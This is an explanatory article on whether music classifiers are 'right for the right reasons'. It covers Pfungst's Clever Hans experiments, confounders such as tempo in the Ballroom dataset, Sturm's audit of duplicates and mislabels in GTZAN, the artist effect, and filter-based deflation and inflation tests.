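# Right for the right reasons: testing whether music and audio models rely on the intended signal

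## Why a correct answer does not show what a model listened to

Music classifiers are programs that label recordings by characteristics such as genre, mood or type of dance. People use them to search and sort collections too large to listen through. Researchers in music information research, the field that builds these programs, mostly judge a classifier by counting how often its labels match those that people gave the same recordings.

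The number of correct answers does not show how a classifier reached them. A recording contains more than the music, such as amplifier hum, traces of a file format, or the voice of a particular singer. If hum is more common in the recordings of one genre than another, a classifier can score well by detecting it. The *intended signal* is the property of the input that the designers want the answer to depend on, given the use they have in mind. A *confounder* is a property that correlates with the labels in a dataset but is not part of the intended signal. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well by using a confounder. The phrase "right for the right reasons" became common in machine learning through the title of a 2017 paper by Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez, who trained models to disregard parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant.

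Music researchers often explain the difficulty by way of a horse that lived in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century.

### Clever Hans

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes a horse that answered questions by tapping his forefoot, nodding or shaking his head. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who showed him daily and never charged a fee. When asked to add two fifths and a half, Hans tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He spelled words, told the time and knew the calendar. He also seemed to understand music. He identified single notes of the C major scale by number and could tell a third from a fifth. When he heard C, D and E together, he shook his head, and when asked which note to leave out, he tapped twice, for D.

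Many people suspected a trick, but nobody could find one. Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a secret code unlikely. In September 1904, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched the performances and reported no deliberate signals. One of the group, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, began a proper investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

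Pfungst mainly tested the horse by asking the same kinds of question in two ways, once when the questioner knew the answer and once when nobody present did. In the second kind of trial, he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on the horse being tired or sulky.

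| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Finding a named word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Naming a note | all right | 1 of 20 |

The only note Hans got right in the last column was E, which called for three taps, and Pfungst had noticed that Hans tended to tap three times whatever the question. For B he tapped eleven times, although he had learned only seven notes.

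These results showed that Hans needed something from the people around him, but did not identify it. Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders. When Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he got 2 of 35 answers right (6%), compared with 89% of 56 when he could. An earlier test had used blinders from von Osten that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Counting them as trials without vision, as von Osten did, would have led to the conclusion that Hans needed no visual cue.

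The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, the questioners jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately, which let him make the horse tap as he pleased without even asking a question. When he suppressed the movements, he could make Hans give wrong answers.

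Pfungst kept the questions and the scoring the same but changed the conditions under which the questions were asked. More sums of the usual kind would not have settled the question, because the questioner would still have known each total. An *intervention* is a deliberate change like this to one factor of an experiment, made to see what depends on it.

### The standard experiment

Most tests of music classifiers check whether the answers are correct without controlling which cues the model can use. They are closer to Clever Hans's courtyard performances than to Pfungst's experiments in the tent. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) gives a small, fully worked example using a dataset called Ballroom. Ballroom contains 698 excerpts of about 30 seconds each, which its makers downloaded around 2004 from a website that sold CDs for ballroom dancing. Each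 excerpt has one of eight labels, such as "Waltz" or "Tango", and these labels are the *ground truth* against which the researchers score a model's answers.

A digital recording is a long list of numbers that measure the sound wave at successive instants. Ten seconds at 22,050 samples per second is 220,500 numbers, so most systems condense the list first. They often compute a *spectrogram*, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A designer may then calculate a few summary numbers, called features, or let a neural network learn its own. The classifier itself is the part that turns features into a label.

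Sturm and Flexer chose features that should capture rhythm. About every 46 milliseconds, they measured how sharply the spectrum was changing, which gives a curve with peaks where notes and drum strokes begin. They compared this curve with copies of itself delayed by 0.23 to 4.14 seconds to find the intervals at which the peaks recur. They then reduced the comparison to 13 numbers per recording.

They next split the collection at random into 488 training and 210 test recordings, and tried seven simple classifiers. Two fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class in the training set. The other five find the one, three, five, seven or nine training recordings most similar to the new one and copy their most common label. *Accuracy*, the share of test recordings for which the classifier's label matches the ground truth, ranged from 66.2% to 71.9%.

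A score like 70% means little unless one knows the *chance levels*, the scores one could get by guessing. Picking among the eight labels at random gave about 12%, and always choosing the most common label in the training set gave 16%. Each of the seven models correctly identified more than 60% of the recordings in a class, averaged over the classes. Sturm and Flexer put the probability of random guessing doing this well at less than e⁻²⁰⁰, so the models had certainly learned something.

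They admit that the example is old-fashioned, since datasets are now far larger and deep networks have largely replaced hand-designed features. They kept it because researchers know the contents of the Ballroom dataset unusually well, and because neither more data nor a different learning method removes the problem that follows.

### What accuracy leaves open

The tempting conclusion is that these models recognise rhythm. The argument against drawing it has three premises.

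First, more than one rule reproduces the labels. Many of the tangos in Ballroom feature strings, piano and accordion, while many quicksteps and jives have brass, piano, vocals and drums, so a program that recognised instruments would score well above chance. A program that only measured tempo would too, because each dance has its own competition tempo. Sturm and Flexer can rule out instrument recognition, since their 13 numbers contain almost no information about timbre, but they cannot rule out tempo.

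Second, a random split puts every regularity of the collection into both the training and test sets, including accidental ones that come from how someone assembled it. Testing on held-out recordings therefore protects against a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not against a confounder that runs through the whole collection.

Third, accuracy depends on the answers and on nothing else. For a rule *f* and a test set of *n* recordings *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ,

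accuracy(*f*) = (1/*n*) × (the number of recordings for which *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ).

This formula depends on the rule only through its outputs on those *n* recordings. Two rules that give the same outputs there have the same accuracy, however much they would disagree about other music. Rules that disagree on the test set can also have the same accuracy, if they make the same number of mistakes. Adding test recordings from the same source only gives a more precise measurement of the same quantity.

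Accuracy alone therefore cannot show which rule a model uses, though this does not mean that the model uses a shortcut. A high score rules out guessing, and knowing the features may rule out other possibilities, but the remaining rules are all still possible whether the score is 70% or 99%.

Suppose a test set holds 100 recordings of class 1 and 100 of class 2, and a faint electrical hum occurs in 95 of the first and 5 of the second. Model A labels a recording class 1 if it detects the hum and class 2 otherwise. It is right on the 95 class 1 recordings with the hum and the 95 class 2 recordings without it, or 190 out of 200. Model B uses the rhythm and is right on 170. If the hum is filtered out and nothing else changes, Model A labels every recording class 2 and is right on only half.

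| | Original test set | Hum filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (detects hum) | 95% | 50% |
| Model B (follows rhythm) | 85% | 85% |

A researcher with only the first column would publish model A, and testing on ten thousand more recordings with the same pattern of hum would lead to the same choice. If model B had also scored 95%, the first column would show no difference between a model that relies on the music and one that relies on the hum. The second column separates them because the filter breaks the link between hum and label, much as Pfungst broke the link between the right answer and the questioner's head movements. This test works only if the filter removes the hum completely and changes nothing else, which is the difficulty von Osten's small blinders caused.

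Researchers have nonetheless relied on counting correct answers. *Classification Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Sturm, 2013) surveyed 467 publications on music genre recognition and found that 82% measured success by classification accuracy. Only about 3% of the work tested a system on music altered in ways that would not change a person's answer. The survey ends in 2012, but a decade later *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (Sturm and Flexer) still described training on one part of a dataset and counting correct answers on another as the field's standard.

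More detailed scores have the same limitation. Recall is the share of a class that a system identifies correctly, precision is the share of its answers for a class that are right, and a confusion table counts how often it mistakes each class for another. All of these are computed from the same pairs of answer and label, so two rules that give the same answers get the same scores. A shortcut can even produce confusions that make musical sense, such as mistaking rock for country but never metal for classical, if similar genres share the confounder. Researchers have often cited such confusions in defence of a system.

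Sturm also examined the errors of three genre classifiers of quite different design, each with a mean accuracy of 80% or more on GTZAN, a widely used benchmark with ten genres. He trained and tested each one repeatedly on different splits and picked out the excerpts that it mislabelled in the same way every time. He then played 24 listeners some of these excerpts, either disco that a system always labelled as another genre or other genres that it always labelled as disco. For each excerpt, listeners saw two labels and had to say which one a human had chosen. Most listeners picked the system's label in only five of the 57 pairings of a system with an excerpt. The systems were mostly about as confident in these mistakes as in their correct answers.

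Sturm concluded that the three systems are probably not recognising genre at all. The listening test does not fully support that conclusion, because the listeners heard only excerpts that the systems persistently misclassified, and a system that relies on the right information could still fail strangely on unusual excerpts. The test shows that a system can reach a respectable accuracy while making mistakes that hardly any person would make, but it does not show what the systems were relying on.

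### The use decides what counts

The right things for a classifier to listen to depend as much on what someone wants it for as on the music. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, builds this into his definition of the problem. His *use case* specifies the music, the form of its recordings, the descriptions a system may return, and the criteria for success. A dataset is only a sample of recordings paired with descriptions. It doesn't include the success criteria, and two people can use the same dataset for different purposes.

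Sturm's example of a complete use case is Shazam, the service that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. Its success criteria might include naming the right song in a noisy room or selling more music. Shazam should rely on the details peculiar to one recording, but a genre classifier that relied on them would have memorized its collection without learning anything about genre.

Tempo is the most common example in this literature. The World DanceSport Federation's rules prescribe a tempo for each competition dance, such as 174 to 180 beats per minute for the Viennese waltz. A program that measures only tempo may work well for a dance teacher who wants competition tracks for a class. A scholar looking for waltz rhythms in village recordings, where bands played at whatever tempo they preferred, would get meaningless results from the same program. Tempo is part of the intended signal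 for the teacher but a confounder for the scholar.

Sturm calls a system a "horse", after Hans, if it appears to solve "a particular problem" but does not. Whether a system is a "horse" therefore depends on which problem it is said to solve. A tempo meter is a "horse" if someone presents it as a recogniser of rhythmic patterns, but not if someone presents it as a tempo meter. Hans, similarly, was superb at detecting small movements of the head. The definition also doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Von Osten was so surprised by the first blinder tests that he flew into a rage at Hans.

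### Internal, construct and external validity

Sturm and Flexer classify these difficulties using terms from experimental science, taken from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. They use "validity" to mean the truth of a conclusion drawn from evidence. An experiment is therefore not valid in itself, and it can support one conclusion but not another.

*Internal validity* concerns causes. The conclusion that the Ballroom models score around 70% *because* they recognise rhythm holds only if there is no other way to get the labels right, and tempo is an obvious alternative. Sturm and Flexer therefore stretched and compressed the test recordings in time while preserving their pitch, which changes the tempo of a waltz but leaves it a waltz. With changes of no more than 15% either way, every model's score fell to a level they could not distinguish from guessing.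 The models clearly depend on tempo. Sturm and Flexer allow that they may use rhythm as well, but the conclusion that rhythm recognition explains the score is not valid.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which an experiment measures what the experimenter means to measure. Here the experimenter means to measure the ability to recognise rhythm but actually counts matches with Ballroom's labels, which can stand for the rhythm of the music, the type of dance, or the tempo set by competition rules. Sturm and Flexer compare this with Pfungst's case, in which the number of correct taps was not evidence of arithmetic until he varied how people posed the questions. In their view, the experiment has to change until success requires recognising rhythm, because a better feature or a more careful statistical test will not fix the mismatch. They find a similar problem where researchers use accuracy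 in genre classification to stand in for how similar two pieces sound or how satisfied a user will be.

Researchers were already inferring musical understanding from scores in 2002. That year, in a paper that became one of the most cited in the field, George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook observed that their classifiers beat random choice and inferred that the features carried some information about genre "and therefore musical content in general". Sturm disputes the step from genre to musical content in general.

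*External validity* concerns whether a causal conclusion still holds for other recordings, other listeners or other circumstances. Ballroom allows a check of this because other researchers returned to the same website more than a decade later and collected 3,484 recordings in the same eight styles. The models from the first experiment scored between 62.2% and 68.2% on them, a few points lower than before, so what they had learned was not specific to the 2004 downloads. But the new recordings came from the same shop and served dancers under the same kind of rules, so the models could still use tempo to identify the style. Because tempo remained a confounder, their success on the new data is weak evidence about which rule they had learned.

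Failure on new data is also ambiguous. Genre classifiers often do much worse on a collection that someone else put together, even when the genre names match. This could be because the classifier relied on a shortcut that doesn't work on the new collection, or because the two collections' annotators meant different things by "rock".

The textbook's fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, concerns only whether two things really vary together. The Ballroom models clearly do better than guessing, but ranking them against each other is less certain. In the single split above, the best Gaussian score on each measure equals or exceeds every nearest-neighbour score. Yet when Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, the best Gaussian model came out ahead only about three times in five. Considering all four types, they argue that the most general conclusion the standard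 experiment supports by itself is that the system has learned something about the dataset.

### When a "horse" is good enough

Sturm considers the objection that an engineer can collect labelled recordings, let the machine find whatever predicts the labels, and use it if it does far better than chance, regardless of what it relies on. He concedes only that this is acceptable for someone who just needs to predict the labels of the recordings in these datasets.

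A shortcut works as long as its confounder still correlates with the label. Suppose an archive transferred nearly all its class 1 tapes on a humming machine and nearly all its class 2 tapes on a silent one, and now wants to sort the rest of the same batch. The hum detector, at 95%, is a better tool for this than the rhythm model. Something similar happened with the later Ballroom recordings, where models that relied heavily on tempo kept working on a decade of new music from the same source.

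Such a case is hard to recognize. The archivist has to know that the system relies on hum in order to judge whether hum will still accompany class 1 next year, and the accuracy does not show that. If the archive repairs the machine, the system's accuracy will drop to 50%, and nobody will notice until someone checks its labels by ear. Hans had the same defect in an extreme form, because he failed when the person asking did not know the answer, which is the only time anyone would have needed his.

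Some claims are about the rule a model uses, such as the claim that a set of features captures rhythm or that a network has learned what distinguishes disco from pop. These claims are false if the model is a "horse", however well it scores.

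## What audits of music datasets found

A classifier can only exploit regularities that its dataset contains, so one way to look for shortcuts is to examine the recordings. George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook introduced GTZAN, the most widely used public dataset in genre recognition, in 2002. It has 1,000 half-minute excerpts, 100 in each of ten genres, but it came without a list of its contents, so for ten years nobody could examine it properly. Sturm audited all of it in *The GTZAN dataset* (2013) and revised some of the figures in *The State of the Art Ten Years After* (2014).

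He counted 100 publications that had tested systems on GTZAN, about half of which used no other dataset. Apart from his own papers, only five gave any sign that someone had listened to even part of the dataset. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, but James Bergstra and colleagues, in one of those five papers, had the impression that no artist appeared twice and thought the excerpts were well labelled.

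### Identifying the excerpts

To identify the 1,000 excerpts in GTZAN, Sturm began with audio fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to a compact code that can be looked up in a database. The service he used held over 30 million songs and recognised 606 of the excerpts. Four of its answers were wrong, including one that identified Metallica's version of the "Imperial March" from *Star Wars* as a track on a CD that helps people sleep. Sturm then identified another 313 excerpts by hand, leaving 81 unidentified. GTZAN contains between 248 artists, if those 81 excerpts all come from artists already on his list, and 329, if each comes from a different new artist.

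To find duplicates, he computed a second kind of fingerprint, modelled on Shazam's, compared every pair of excerpts and listened to the pairs that matched.

| Kind of repetition | Number found |
|---|---|
| Exact: two files hold essentially the same stretch of sound | 50 |
| Recording: two excerpts seem to come from one recording, but the fingerprints do not match | 21 |
| Version: two excerpts are different performances of one song | 13 |

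Thirteen of the exact repetitions are excerpts of the saxophonist Coleman Hawkins in the jazz category. "Lady Marmalade" and "Bootylicious" each appear four times in pop. One excerpt of Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down" appears in both rock and metal, so a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same sound must get one of the two wrong. Sturm also listened to every excerpt for damage and found static, clipping and a reggae excerpt whose last 25 seconds are useless.

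Duplicates distort a test in two ways. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a system can label the test copy by recognising it from training. If both copies are in the test set, one success or failure counts twice.

### What counts as a wrong label

Deciding that a label is wrong requires some idea of what it means. In an earlier version of the audit, Sturm relied on textbook descriptions, under which a country song should have a banjo or mandolin, some twang in the singing and lyrics about hard times. He stopped because GTZAN's categories don't match their names. Its blues category includes a lot of zydeco and Cajun music from Louisiana, and its disco category includes plenty of 1980s pop. He instead defined each GTZAN label by what listeners say about the excerpts that have it.

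The listeners were users of last.fm, a music service where people tag songs and artists with labels such as "blues" or "female vocalists". Last.fm gives each tag a count from 0 to 100, depending on how many of a song's taggers chose it. For each genre, Sturm added up the counts and kept the most popular tags that together made up more than half of the total. He then scored every excerpt against every genre. For each of the genre's top tags that the excerpt also had, he multiplied the tag's share of the excerpt's total by its share of the genre's total, and summed the products. He called an excerpt mislabelled if its score for its own genre was less than a tenth of what a perfectly typical excerpt would get, or if its score for another genre was too high. This rule flagged 93 excerpts.

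GTZAN labels "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun as country. The song's most popular tag is "zydeco", followed by "cajun", with "country" far behind. GTZAN's blues category includes zydeco, so by this measure the song fits blues better than country. Sturm says only that a system that had learned from GTZAN might not be wrong to answer "blues", not that the song is blues.

Sturm used the mislabellings to estimate what a "perfect" system would score. Such a system would give every excerpt the genre that its tags fit best, so it would disagree with GTZAN on the mislabelled excerpts. Where the tags fitted two genres about equally well, Sturm counted half an excerpt for each. The perfect system would agree with all 100 labels in each of blues and classical, 99 in each of country and reggae, 98 in jazz, 96.5 in hip hop, 95.6 in pop, 92 in disco, 90 in metal and 75 in rock. The total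 is 945.1 out of 1,000, or about 94.5%. A system that scores higher is probably reproducing some labels that listeners would dispute.

The estimate is rough because it rests on the 59 mislabellings that Sturm listed and assumes that the 81 unidentified excerpts have correct labels. If all 93 counted as disagreements, the figure would be nearer 91%. In 2014, he used a simpler rule, which flagged 52 "potential" mislabellings and gave 94.8%. The total changed little, but the list changed a good deal. The 2013 list includes six rock excerpts by Ani DiFranco and eight by Simply Red, and the later one keeps only two of these fourteen. Some identifications also changed, with the same disco excerpt attributed to Billy Ocean in one version and Cheryl Lynn in the other.

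### The artist effect

Artists who appear many times in a dataset create a subtler problem than duplicates do. Bob Marley performs 35 of the 100 reggae excerpts, and a random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set. A system can then learn to recognise Marley's voice, his band or the sound of his records, and label an excerpt "reggae" whenever it detects them. It would classify Marley's excerpts correctly without having learned anything that applies to other reggae musicians.

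The *artist effect* is the drop in measured performance when no artist appears in both the training and the test set. The *album effect* is the same drop when no album appears in both, since tracks on an album usually share musicians, a studio and an engineer. Michael Mandel and Dan Ellis reported in 2005 that shared albums inflated scores, and Elias Pampalk and colleagues reported the same for shared artists that year. The usual remedy is an *artist filter*, which keeps all of an artist's recordings in either the training set or the test set. It also deals with most of the album effect, because most albums are by one artist.

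Flexer showed in 2007 that having the same artists in the training and test sets helps some methods more than others. Systems that modelled individual songs had seemed better than those that modelled whole genres, and features that describe the spectrum had seemed better than "fluctuation patterns", which describe how loudness rises and falls over time. Both advantages vanished when he applied an artist filter. One would expect this if the favoured methods were good at recognising the sound of a particular singer or studio.

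Research on music similarity has the same problem. Flexer and Schnitzer (2010) point out in *Effects of Album and Artist Filters in Audio Similarity* that researchers often treat high genre accuracy as a sign of a good similarity measure. Someone who only wants to sort more songs by the same artists has no reason to filter by artist, but almost every claim about recognising genre implies that the system will work on artists absent from its training data.

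### Testing five systems

An audit can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a particular model uses it, because models differ in what they can exploit. If a test excerpt is an exact copy of a training excerpt, a nearest-neighbour classifier will find the match at distance zero and copy its label. One extra copy has little effect on a classifier that summarises each genre by an average and a spread. Sturm therefore followed the audit with an experiment on five kinds of system.

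Three of the five classifiers were simple and used the same features, mostly numbers that describe the shape of the spectrum. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the other two fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each genre. The last two classifiers, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, were state of the art, and both had scored 83% on GTZAN in earlier tests. SRCAM approximates a new excerpt using a few training excerpts, so it is related to the nearest-neighbour method. MAPsCAT also fits bell-shaped distributions, but to a much more detailed description of the sound.

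Sturm trained each system on one half of GTZAN, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. He divided the dataset in four ways:

- at random, ten times over;
- at random, ten times over, after removing 68 repetitions and two distorted excerpts;
- once with an artist filter, choosing the artists by hand so that both halves had similar music, such as Delta blues and zydeco within the blues category;
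- with the artist filter and without the repetitions and distorted excerpts.

Removing the repetitions from the random splits barely changed average accuracy, except for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which fell from about 63% to about 60%. SRCAM's accuracy did fall in the genres with the most repetitions. The artist filter had a much larger effect. It lowered average accuracy over the ten genres by 7 percentage points for one of the simple bell-curve systems and by 25 points for MAPsCAT. SRCAM's average fell by 22 points when Sturm both applied the filter and removed the repetitions. With the filter applied, removing the repetitions changed very little, because the filter had already put both copies of each excerpt on the same side of the split.

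The artist filter also changed the rank of every system except SRCAM, which stayed first. To compare two systems, Sturm took the excerpts that exactly one of them got right and tested whether either system won more of these than chance would predict. On the random splits, MAPsCAT beat all three simple systems. With the artist filter, he could not distinguish it from either of the bell-curve systems. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which had tied with one of those on the random splits, came last with the filter.

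These results show that scores from the same faulty dataset may not be comparable. Reviewers of the audit had argued that they are, even if all of them are too high, because every system faces the same faults. This would be true if the faults added about the same amount to every score, but in Sturm's experiment they added between 7 and 25 points. A lead of as much as 18 points on a random split could therefore disappear when an artist filter is used. SRCAM and MAPsCAT had earlier outscored more than half of the published results on GTZAN, and both ended up below 56%. Nobody knows how far the other published systems would have fallen, because their scores came from splits without an artist filter. The published scores therefore can't show which of those systems is best, even at reproducing GTZAN's labels.

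The size of a system's loss doesn't show exactly how much it relied on recognising artists, because the filter also makes the legitimate task harder. A system has to learn blues from four or five artists and then recognise it in others. SRCAM's score for blues, on a measure that combines precision and recall, fell by 62 points, but a person who had heard only four blues artists might also struggle. Sturm also used just one filtered split, against ten random ones, so his figures don't show how much the results depend on which artists ended up in which half. The argument against comparing published scores still holds, since it requires only that systems lose different amounts. Further experiments would be needed to show that MAPsCAT relies on recognising the artist, and still more to show whether it uses the voice, the band or the studio.

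An audit is also limited to what the auditor can notice. Sturm listened to every excerpt in GTZAN, but people can't hear the content below 20 Hz, which a classifier can still use.

### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers thought the audit was pointless because, they said, recent work no longer used GTZAN, most people already agreed it should be dropped, and better datasets were available. Sturm replied that more papers had used GTZAN in the previous three years than in its first eight, and that none of them mentioned an agreement to drop it. GTZAN's continued use is a good reason to publish an audit, but it doesn't rebut the claim that better datasets were available, since people can keep using a bad one out of habit.

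Some critics said GTZAN's worst fault was its size, because 1,000 excerpts are too few to represent ten genres. Sturm largely agreed. But a larger or newer collection can also contain duplicates and repeated artists, and a larger one is much harder to check by ear.

Sturm did not want researchers to abandon GTZAN. Real music collections have faults too, and a dataset with known faults is useful for testing how systems respond to them. He objected to treating 94.8% as the new perfect score and otherwise carrying on as before.

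### GTZAN in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have mostly kept using GTZAN as before. *Music Genre Classification Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) presents it as a standard benchmark and a "robust foundation" for telling genres apart. *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) includes it among the tasks for judging general-purpose audio models. *Latent Fourier Transform* (2026) uses it for one experiment specifically because that experiment needs "high-quality genre labels", even though a quarter of GTZAN's rock labels are open to dispute.

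*TinyMU* (2026) uses GTZAN only to test a model that answers questions about music, so copies of test excerpts can't leak in from a GTZAN training split. Disputed labels still affect the model's score, and repeated excerpts still count more than once. Repeated excerpts also matter in *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?* (2026), which uses all 1,000 tracks as starting points for generated music.

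*ResMamba* (Zhang and Qu, 2026) is an example of current practice. Its neural network scored 88.99% on 999 GTZAN tracks, compared with 88.64% for the best published system in its table. Zhang and Qu split the tracks at random into five folds, keeping the genres in proportion, and tested on each fold after training on the other four. They left out an artist filter to match the procedure of earlier studies. Unfiltered splits probably persist because each new paper needs a result that it can compare with earlier ones.

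Zhang and Qu also state that their training and test sets share no audio, since every track stays whole within one fold. But GTZAN stores its exact repetitions as separate tracks, and the only file they report leaving out was one they could not read. If 100 tracks of a genre are split at random into five folds of 20, the two copies of an excerpt end up in different folds about four times in five. Most of the 50 repetitions that Sturm found will therefore have had a copy in the training set. The effect on the final score may be small, as it was for most of Sturm's systems, but the lead over the next system is only 0.35 points, much less than the standard deviation of 1.58 points between folds. The next system's score has a similar problem. As Zhang and Qu note, it comes from a study that cut songs into shorter clips and treated the clips as independent, so parts of one song could appear in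 both the training and test sets.

Zhang and Qu also mention that Yang and colleagues scored 82.4% in a stricter test on GTZAN, with an artist filter and near-duplicates removed, but they left this figure out of their table because it was not directly comparable. The gap between 82.4% and 88.99% doesn't measure the artist effect, since the two systems differ in other ways. But 82.4% is far above what SRCAM and MAPsCAT scored with a filter in 2013. Some of that improvement may come from training on 80% of the data instead of half, but it suggests that newer systems learn more that carries over to unfamiliar artists.

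The same worries apply to the Free Music Archive (FMA) dataset, a larger collection that researchers often use alongside GTZAN. Odle and Lin, whose work Zhang and Qu describe, tested a range of systems on both datasets using a uniform procedure. Every system scored lower than other researchers commonly report. Odle and Lin blamed inconsistent methods and leakage between training and test data in earlier studies. Leakage is a plausible cause, but lower scores alone don't establish it, because a uniform procedure may also suit some systems less well than their designers' settings.

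FMA has an official split in which no artist appears in both the training and test sets. Zhang and Qu used this split on the 25,000-track version, where their model scored 65.75% and a standard older network scored 62.99% under the same conditions. Their design's advantage therefore did not depend on sharing artists between the two sets. On the 8,000-track version, they again split by track to match earlier studies.

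Other datasets also build in the filter. MTG-Jamendo, a collection of over 55,000 tracks by about 16,000 artists, comes with a split in which no artist appears in more than one part, and *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) uses that split. *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (2026) applies the filter during retrieval, skipping songs by the same artist when it searches for the songs most similar to a given one. This is possible only if the dataset names the artists, and GTZAN did not name them until Sturm identified most of them.

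## Altering recordings in ways that should not matter

An artist filter changes which recordings a model is trained and tested on. Researchers can also keep the model and the split fixed and change the sound of the test recordings. An *irrelevant transformation* is a change to a recording that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, a country song played on a radio with weak bass is still a country song. If a model labels the original "country" and the radio version "disco", its output depended on something the radio altered that a listener judging the genre would ignore.

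Whether a change is irrelevant depends on what the model is classifying. Turning down the treble doesn't affect whether someone is singing, but it matters a good deal if the labels are "lo-fi" and "hi-fi". Even if a model keeps its answer, it may still rely on a confounder that the change didn't affect. For example, a treble cut would not reveal that a model relies on content below 20 Hz.

### Deflation and inflation

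Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, made this idea into a procedure. He applied it to three leading systems and concluded that they got excellent scores without using musical knowledge. Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, worked out a formal version for autotagging, the task of attaching words such as "vocals" to recordings. They start with a trained model, which stays fixed throughout, and a test set on which it does clearly better than chance. *Deflation* then goes as follows:

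1. Find the test recordings that the model labels correctly.
2. Pick an irrelevant transformation, such as a filter, and apply it to all of them.
3. Set aside the altered recordings that the model now gets wrong.
4. Try a new transformation on the originals of the rest, and continue until the score is no better than chance.

In *inflation*, the tester applies the same procedure to the recordings the model mislabelled, altering them until the model gets nearly all of them right.

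"No better than chance" needs a definition, because guesses can favour one label. For two labels, Gouyon and colleagues compare the model with a program that answers "vocals" with a fixed probability, whatever the recording. They calculate the program's chance of doing at least as well as the model on both kinds of recording, using the fixed probability that makes this chance highest. If the chance is above 1%, they count the model as no better than guessing.

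The model learns nothing during this, so its ability to recognise singing stays the same. They argue that if its score can still be moved from chance to near perfection, the score is not a valid indicator of that ability.

### Mild equalisation

The first test of this kind applied filters to a single song. Sturm (2012), in *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, rebuilt two of the best genre classifiers of the time, SRCAM and AdaBFFs. He later used SRCAM in the GTZAN audit. AdaBFFs combined 2,500 very simple rules into a weighted vote. In ordinary tests on GTZAN, SRCAM was right 82% of the time and AdaBFFs 78%.

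Sturm trained two genre classifiers, AdaBFFs and SRCAM, on the whole of GTZAN and gave them 30 seconds of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western Swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys. Both labelled it country. He then split the sound into 94 frequency bands. By switching different combinations of bands on or off, he got AdaBFFs to give the song each of GTZAN's ten labels and SRCAM to give it eight of them.

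Some of those labels required removing most of the sound, which makes them weak evidence. But with most of the bands still on, AdaBFFs called the song disco, pop, reggae or rock, and SRCAM called it disco, jazz, pop or reggae. Sturm listened to these versions and thought no person would make such mistakes. He got similar results with songs by Megadeth and Bell Biv DeVoe. In a draft of the paper, he conceded that this sensitivity is unsurprising in systems that depend so heavily on the spectrum, but thought it raised the question of how they score so well.

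The 2014 experiment by Gouyon and colleagues is much more careful. They asked only whether a recording contains singing, which has a clearer answer than genre. They checked the labels by ear and applied an artist filter. They trained three kinds of system, including SRCAM, on different parts of three datasets, producing 24 models. Their filters divided the sound into 96 bands and turned down randomly selected bands by at most 20 decibels.

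Deflation reduced the systems' performance to the level of guessing, while inflation raised their F-scores, which combine precision and recall, to between 0.89 and 1.0. On one dataset, a system that started at about 0.85 moved sharply in both directions within ten rounds. For any two systems on any of the test sets, Gouyon and colleagues could also find filters that made the first perform significantly better than the second, and other filters that reversed the ranking.

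A cut of 20 decibels reduces the power in a band to a hundredth, so a listener may well notice it. Gouyon and colleagues call their altered recordings "perceptually indistinguishable" from the originals, meaning that a person who would describe one as having vocals would describe the other the same way. They tested this by having 152 listeners judge 32 recordings, half of them filtered. The listeners were correct about 98% of the time, and filtering made no significant difference to their accuracy. The test doesn't show that the filters are inaudible, but the argument depends only on the filters not changing the correct answer. Sturm's 2012 experiment has no comparable check, because he judged the filtered songs himself.

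### What a search for failures can show

A bigger problem is that deflation searches for failures. Suppose a filter changes 5% of a model's correct answers, and each new filter affects a different, random 5%. If a tester applies one filter to the whole test set, a model with 85% accuracy loses about four points and looks fairly robust. If the tester instead runs ten rounds of deflation and keeps every failure, only 60% of the originally correct answers remain, and the same model's accuracy falls to 51%, about what guessing would give with two equally common labels.

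Gouyon and colleagues would answer that they are testing whether the original score means anything, not robustness, which is how well a system does under harder conditions. They think the score should hold for every version of the test set that sounds the same to a person. That standard seems too demanding. An examiner who keeps only the questions a student got wrong can fail almost anyone, but that doesn't make the original exam invalid. Deflation does show that, for many recordings, the model's answer depends on a balance of frequencies that listeners disregard when they decide whether someone is singing.

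Gouyon and colleagues also think their systems had probably learned some unidentified confounder. They give the example of a dataset in which every recording with vocals is loud and every recording without them is quiet. Alternatively, the filters may produce sounds unlike anything in the training set, and a model that uses sensible cues on ordinary recordings may fail on these.

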